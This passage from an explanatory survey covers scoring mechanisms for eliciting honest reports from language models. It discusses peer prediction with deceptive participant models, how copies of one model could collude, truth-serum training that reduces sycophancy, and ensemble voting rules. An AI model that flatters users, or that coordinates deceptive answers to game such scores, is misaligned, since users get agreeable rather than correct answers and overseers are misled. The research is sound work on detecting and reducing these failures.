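| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The paper attributes the low values to correlating a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't explain the negative values and explains little of why the others are low, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8. Correlations based on averages over whole subjects are higher in mathematics (0.80) and overall (0.50), but they are 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

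The results also depend on the choice of expert. When Qwen2.5-7B was the participant, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy above the deceptive one on 80% of questions, but an expert with 3 billion did so on only 44%. The researchers recommend testing experts on questions with known answers, so the center still needs some answers it can check.

The number of deceptive participants also matters. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still earned more when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems don't cover groups that collude.

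A center can also compare texts without reading token probabilities. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) asks a model whether two texts have the same source. This gives a measure like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which subtracts agreement across airlines from agreement on one airline. Any company's model can answer this question, including the many that don't provide token probabilities.

### One model's samples as its own peers

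The Bayesian truth serum needs a large group of peers with a common prior. A center can produce such a group by sampling one model many times. Mytsyk and colleagues used this approach to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want.

They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question, which followed a statement of the user's opinion. Each response contained an answer and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They scored all 64 responses with the truth serum and trained the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they asked the scored model for both reports.

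Suppose that, without pressure, 10% of the samples would be "true". If the user favors "true" and one response in five follows the user, the share of "true" answers becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. If the predictions have stayed at 10%, "true" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.28/0.10) = 1.03, while "false" scores ln(0.72/0.90) = −0.22. The serum would therefore reward sycophancy at first. The prediction score corrects this over time by pushing the predictions toward 28%. After that, answers can score higher only by carrying information about the model's belief, which copying the user's opinion does not provide.

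In the main experiment with the open model SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training without the prediction score removed the improvement, and the samples all ended up giving the same answer. A group of identical answers scores zero, but because every response in the group gets the same score, training does not push the model toward different answers.

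These figures come from 100 test questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The prompt also asks for a forecast about people, while the score uses the model's other samples. If models predict their own behavior as poorly as *Strangers to Themselves* suggests, the question about people may be easier, but the forecast could still be wrong about the samples.

The incentive theory doesn't fully explain the result. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four mechanisms under which honesty is an equilibrium. The original truth serum and the peer truth serum reduced sycophancy, but two versions of Witkowski and Parkes's robust serum did not. The researchers suspect that higher rewards for rarer answers explain the difference. They prove that honest answers have a higher expected reward than sycophantic ones in large groups, but not that training reduces sycophancy.

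Sampling gives every response the same prior, so an assumption that is among the hardest to justify for human agents holds almost by construction. But the samples are independent only given the model's belief, so they don't give the center independent evidence about the world. If that belief is wrong, more samples will show the wrong belief more clearly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined wrong consensus, in which a model's samples settle on a wrong answer, on the science test GPQA. The observed wrong-consensus share was between 42% and 60%, while a simulation that ignored differences in difficulty between questions predicted at most 0.6% in three of four settings and 8.8% in the fourth. Hard questions with one tempting wrong answer could produce this pattern, but the study's results can't establish whether the training data makes that answer tempting.

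Copies can also coordinate without communicating, because they process the same prompt in the same way. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that no common rule for choosing answers earns a higher information score than honesty in a large group. But a rule that reverses every answer earns just as much, and they rely on the model starting out close to honest. Their proof assumes that each answer depends only on the model's belief and an independent random draw. It does not cover copies that all react to some irrelevant feature of a question, as students might react to an essay's length.

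### Combining several models' answers

Different models might provide the independent evidence that copies of one model lack. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) combine different models' answers with each model's predictions of the others' answers. They count how often model i gives each answer when model j gives a particular one, over many questions, and use these frequencies as j's predictions about i instead of asking j for them.

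If the models' errors were independent given the truth, and the center knew their accuracies, the best method would be a weighted vote. For a question with K options, a model with accuracy x gets the weight

ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

With two options, accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% give weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The other three models therefore outvote the best one only when they all disagree with it. If the center doesn't know the answers, it can estimate accuracies from how often pairs of models agree, just as a website could estimate how often its stand-in for the truth was wrong.

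Ai and colleagues also tried the surprisingly popular rule and found that it does worse than a majority vote. Suppose two models are always right and two answer at random, and on one question both random models choose the wrong answer. The vote is tied at two each. Because the reliable models always agree, their agreement is predictable and the rule discounts it. The predicted count is 2.33 votes for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer wins because its two votes are more than predicted.

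Their alternative, *inverse surprising popularity*, subtracts the votes the center would have predicted if every model had given a different answer. The expected votes for the right answer are then 1.67, and it wins. They argue that the original rule corrects mistakes common among people, and that language models show less of this bias. Their method also removes the pattern that the original rule used in the airline example. They shuffle the option labels at random, so no answer is rarer than another in advance, and their predictions are averages over many questions. Such averages can't provide a prediction about a particular question, like a person's belief that most people will wrongly name Philadelphia.

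On real questions, the gains were small. With GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, the accuracies were:

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (preferences between responses) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will leave a maternal health program) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

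The center couldn't have identified the best single model without known answers, but on MMLU that model still beat every combination.

The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but models that learned from the same text may agree because they learned the same mistakes. The method would then give those models more weight. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, connects the value of a crowd of models to how weakly their errors are correlated. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that models often produce the same wrong solution to programming problems. When models share errors in this way, extra reports add little evidence, as with reports from 20 passengers on one delayed plane.

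Ai and colleagues tested this on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The weighted vote did best but was right on only 24.8% of them, compared with 18.7% for inverse surprising popularity and 17.2% for majority voting. The center can't identify such questions in advance, because doing so requires knowing the right answers.

### Preference labels from human raters

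Developers also train language models on human judgments. A rater reads two responses to the same request and says which is better, and the developers fit a reward to many such labels. Each label is an information report with two possible values, and nobody can look up the rater's true opinion. Careful reading takes effort, so the rater is in much the same position as a student grading essays.

Careless labels distort the estimated reward. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the first response with probability e^d/(1 + e^d), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. If 80% of careful raters prefer the first response, d is 1.39. If 30% of the raters instead choose at random, the share preferring the first response falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%, and the estimated difference falls to 0.90. If that 30% always choose the longer response, and the second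 is longer, the share falls to 56% and the estimated difference to 0.24. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct either error.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, therefore treat both effort and truthfulness as part of a rater's strategy. They define three desirable properties of a payment scheme, concerning equilibria among uninformed raters, honesty as an equilibrium, and competition in effort. They propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three. By Waggoner and Chen's result, a scheme that pays on the labels alone always has some uninformative equilibrium, and can at most make it unattractive. Raters could also agree to judge by length, as the graders could.

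Honest labels can still train a model badly. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their labels rewards agreement over truth. A rater who likes the flattering response and says so has reported her preference accurately. But if the developers wanted to know which response is correct, her label, like the vote for Philadelphia, is honest but reflects a bias that many people share, in this case a weakness for flattery.
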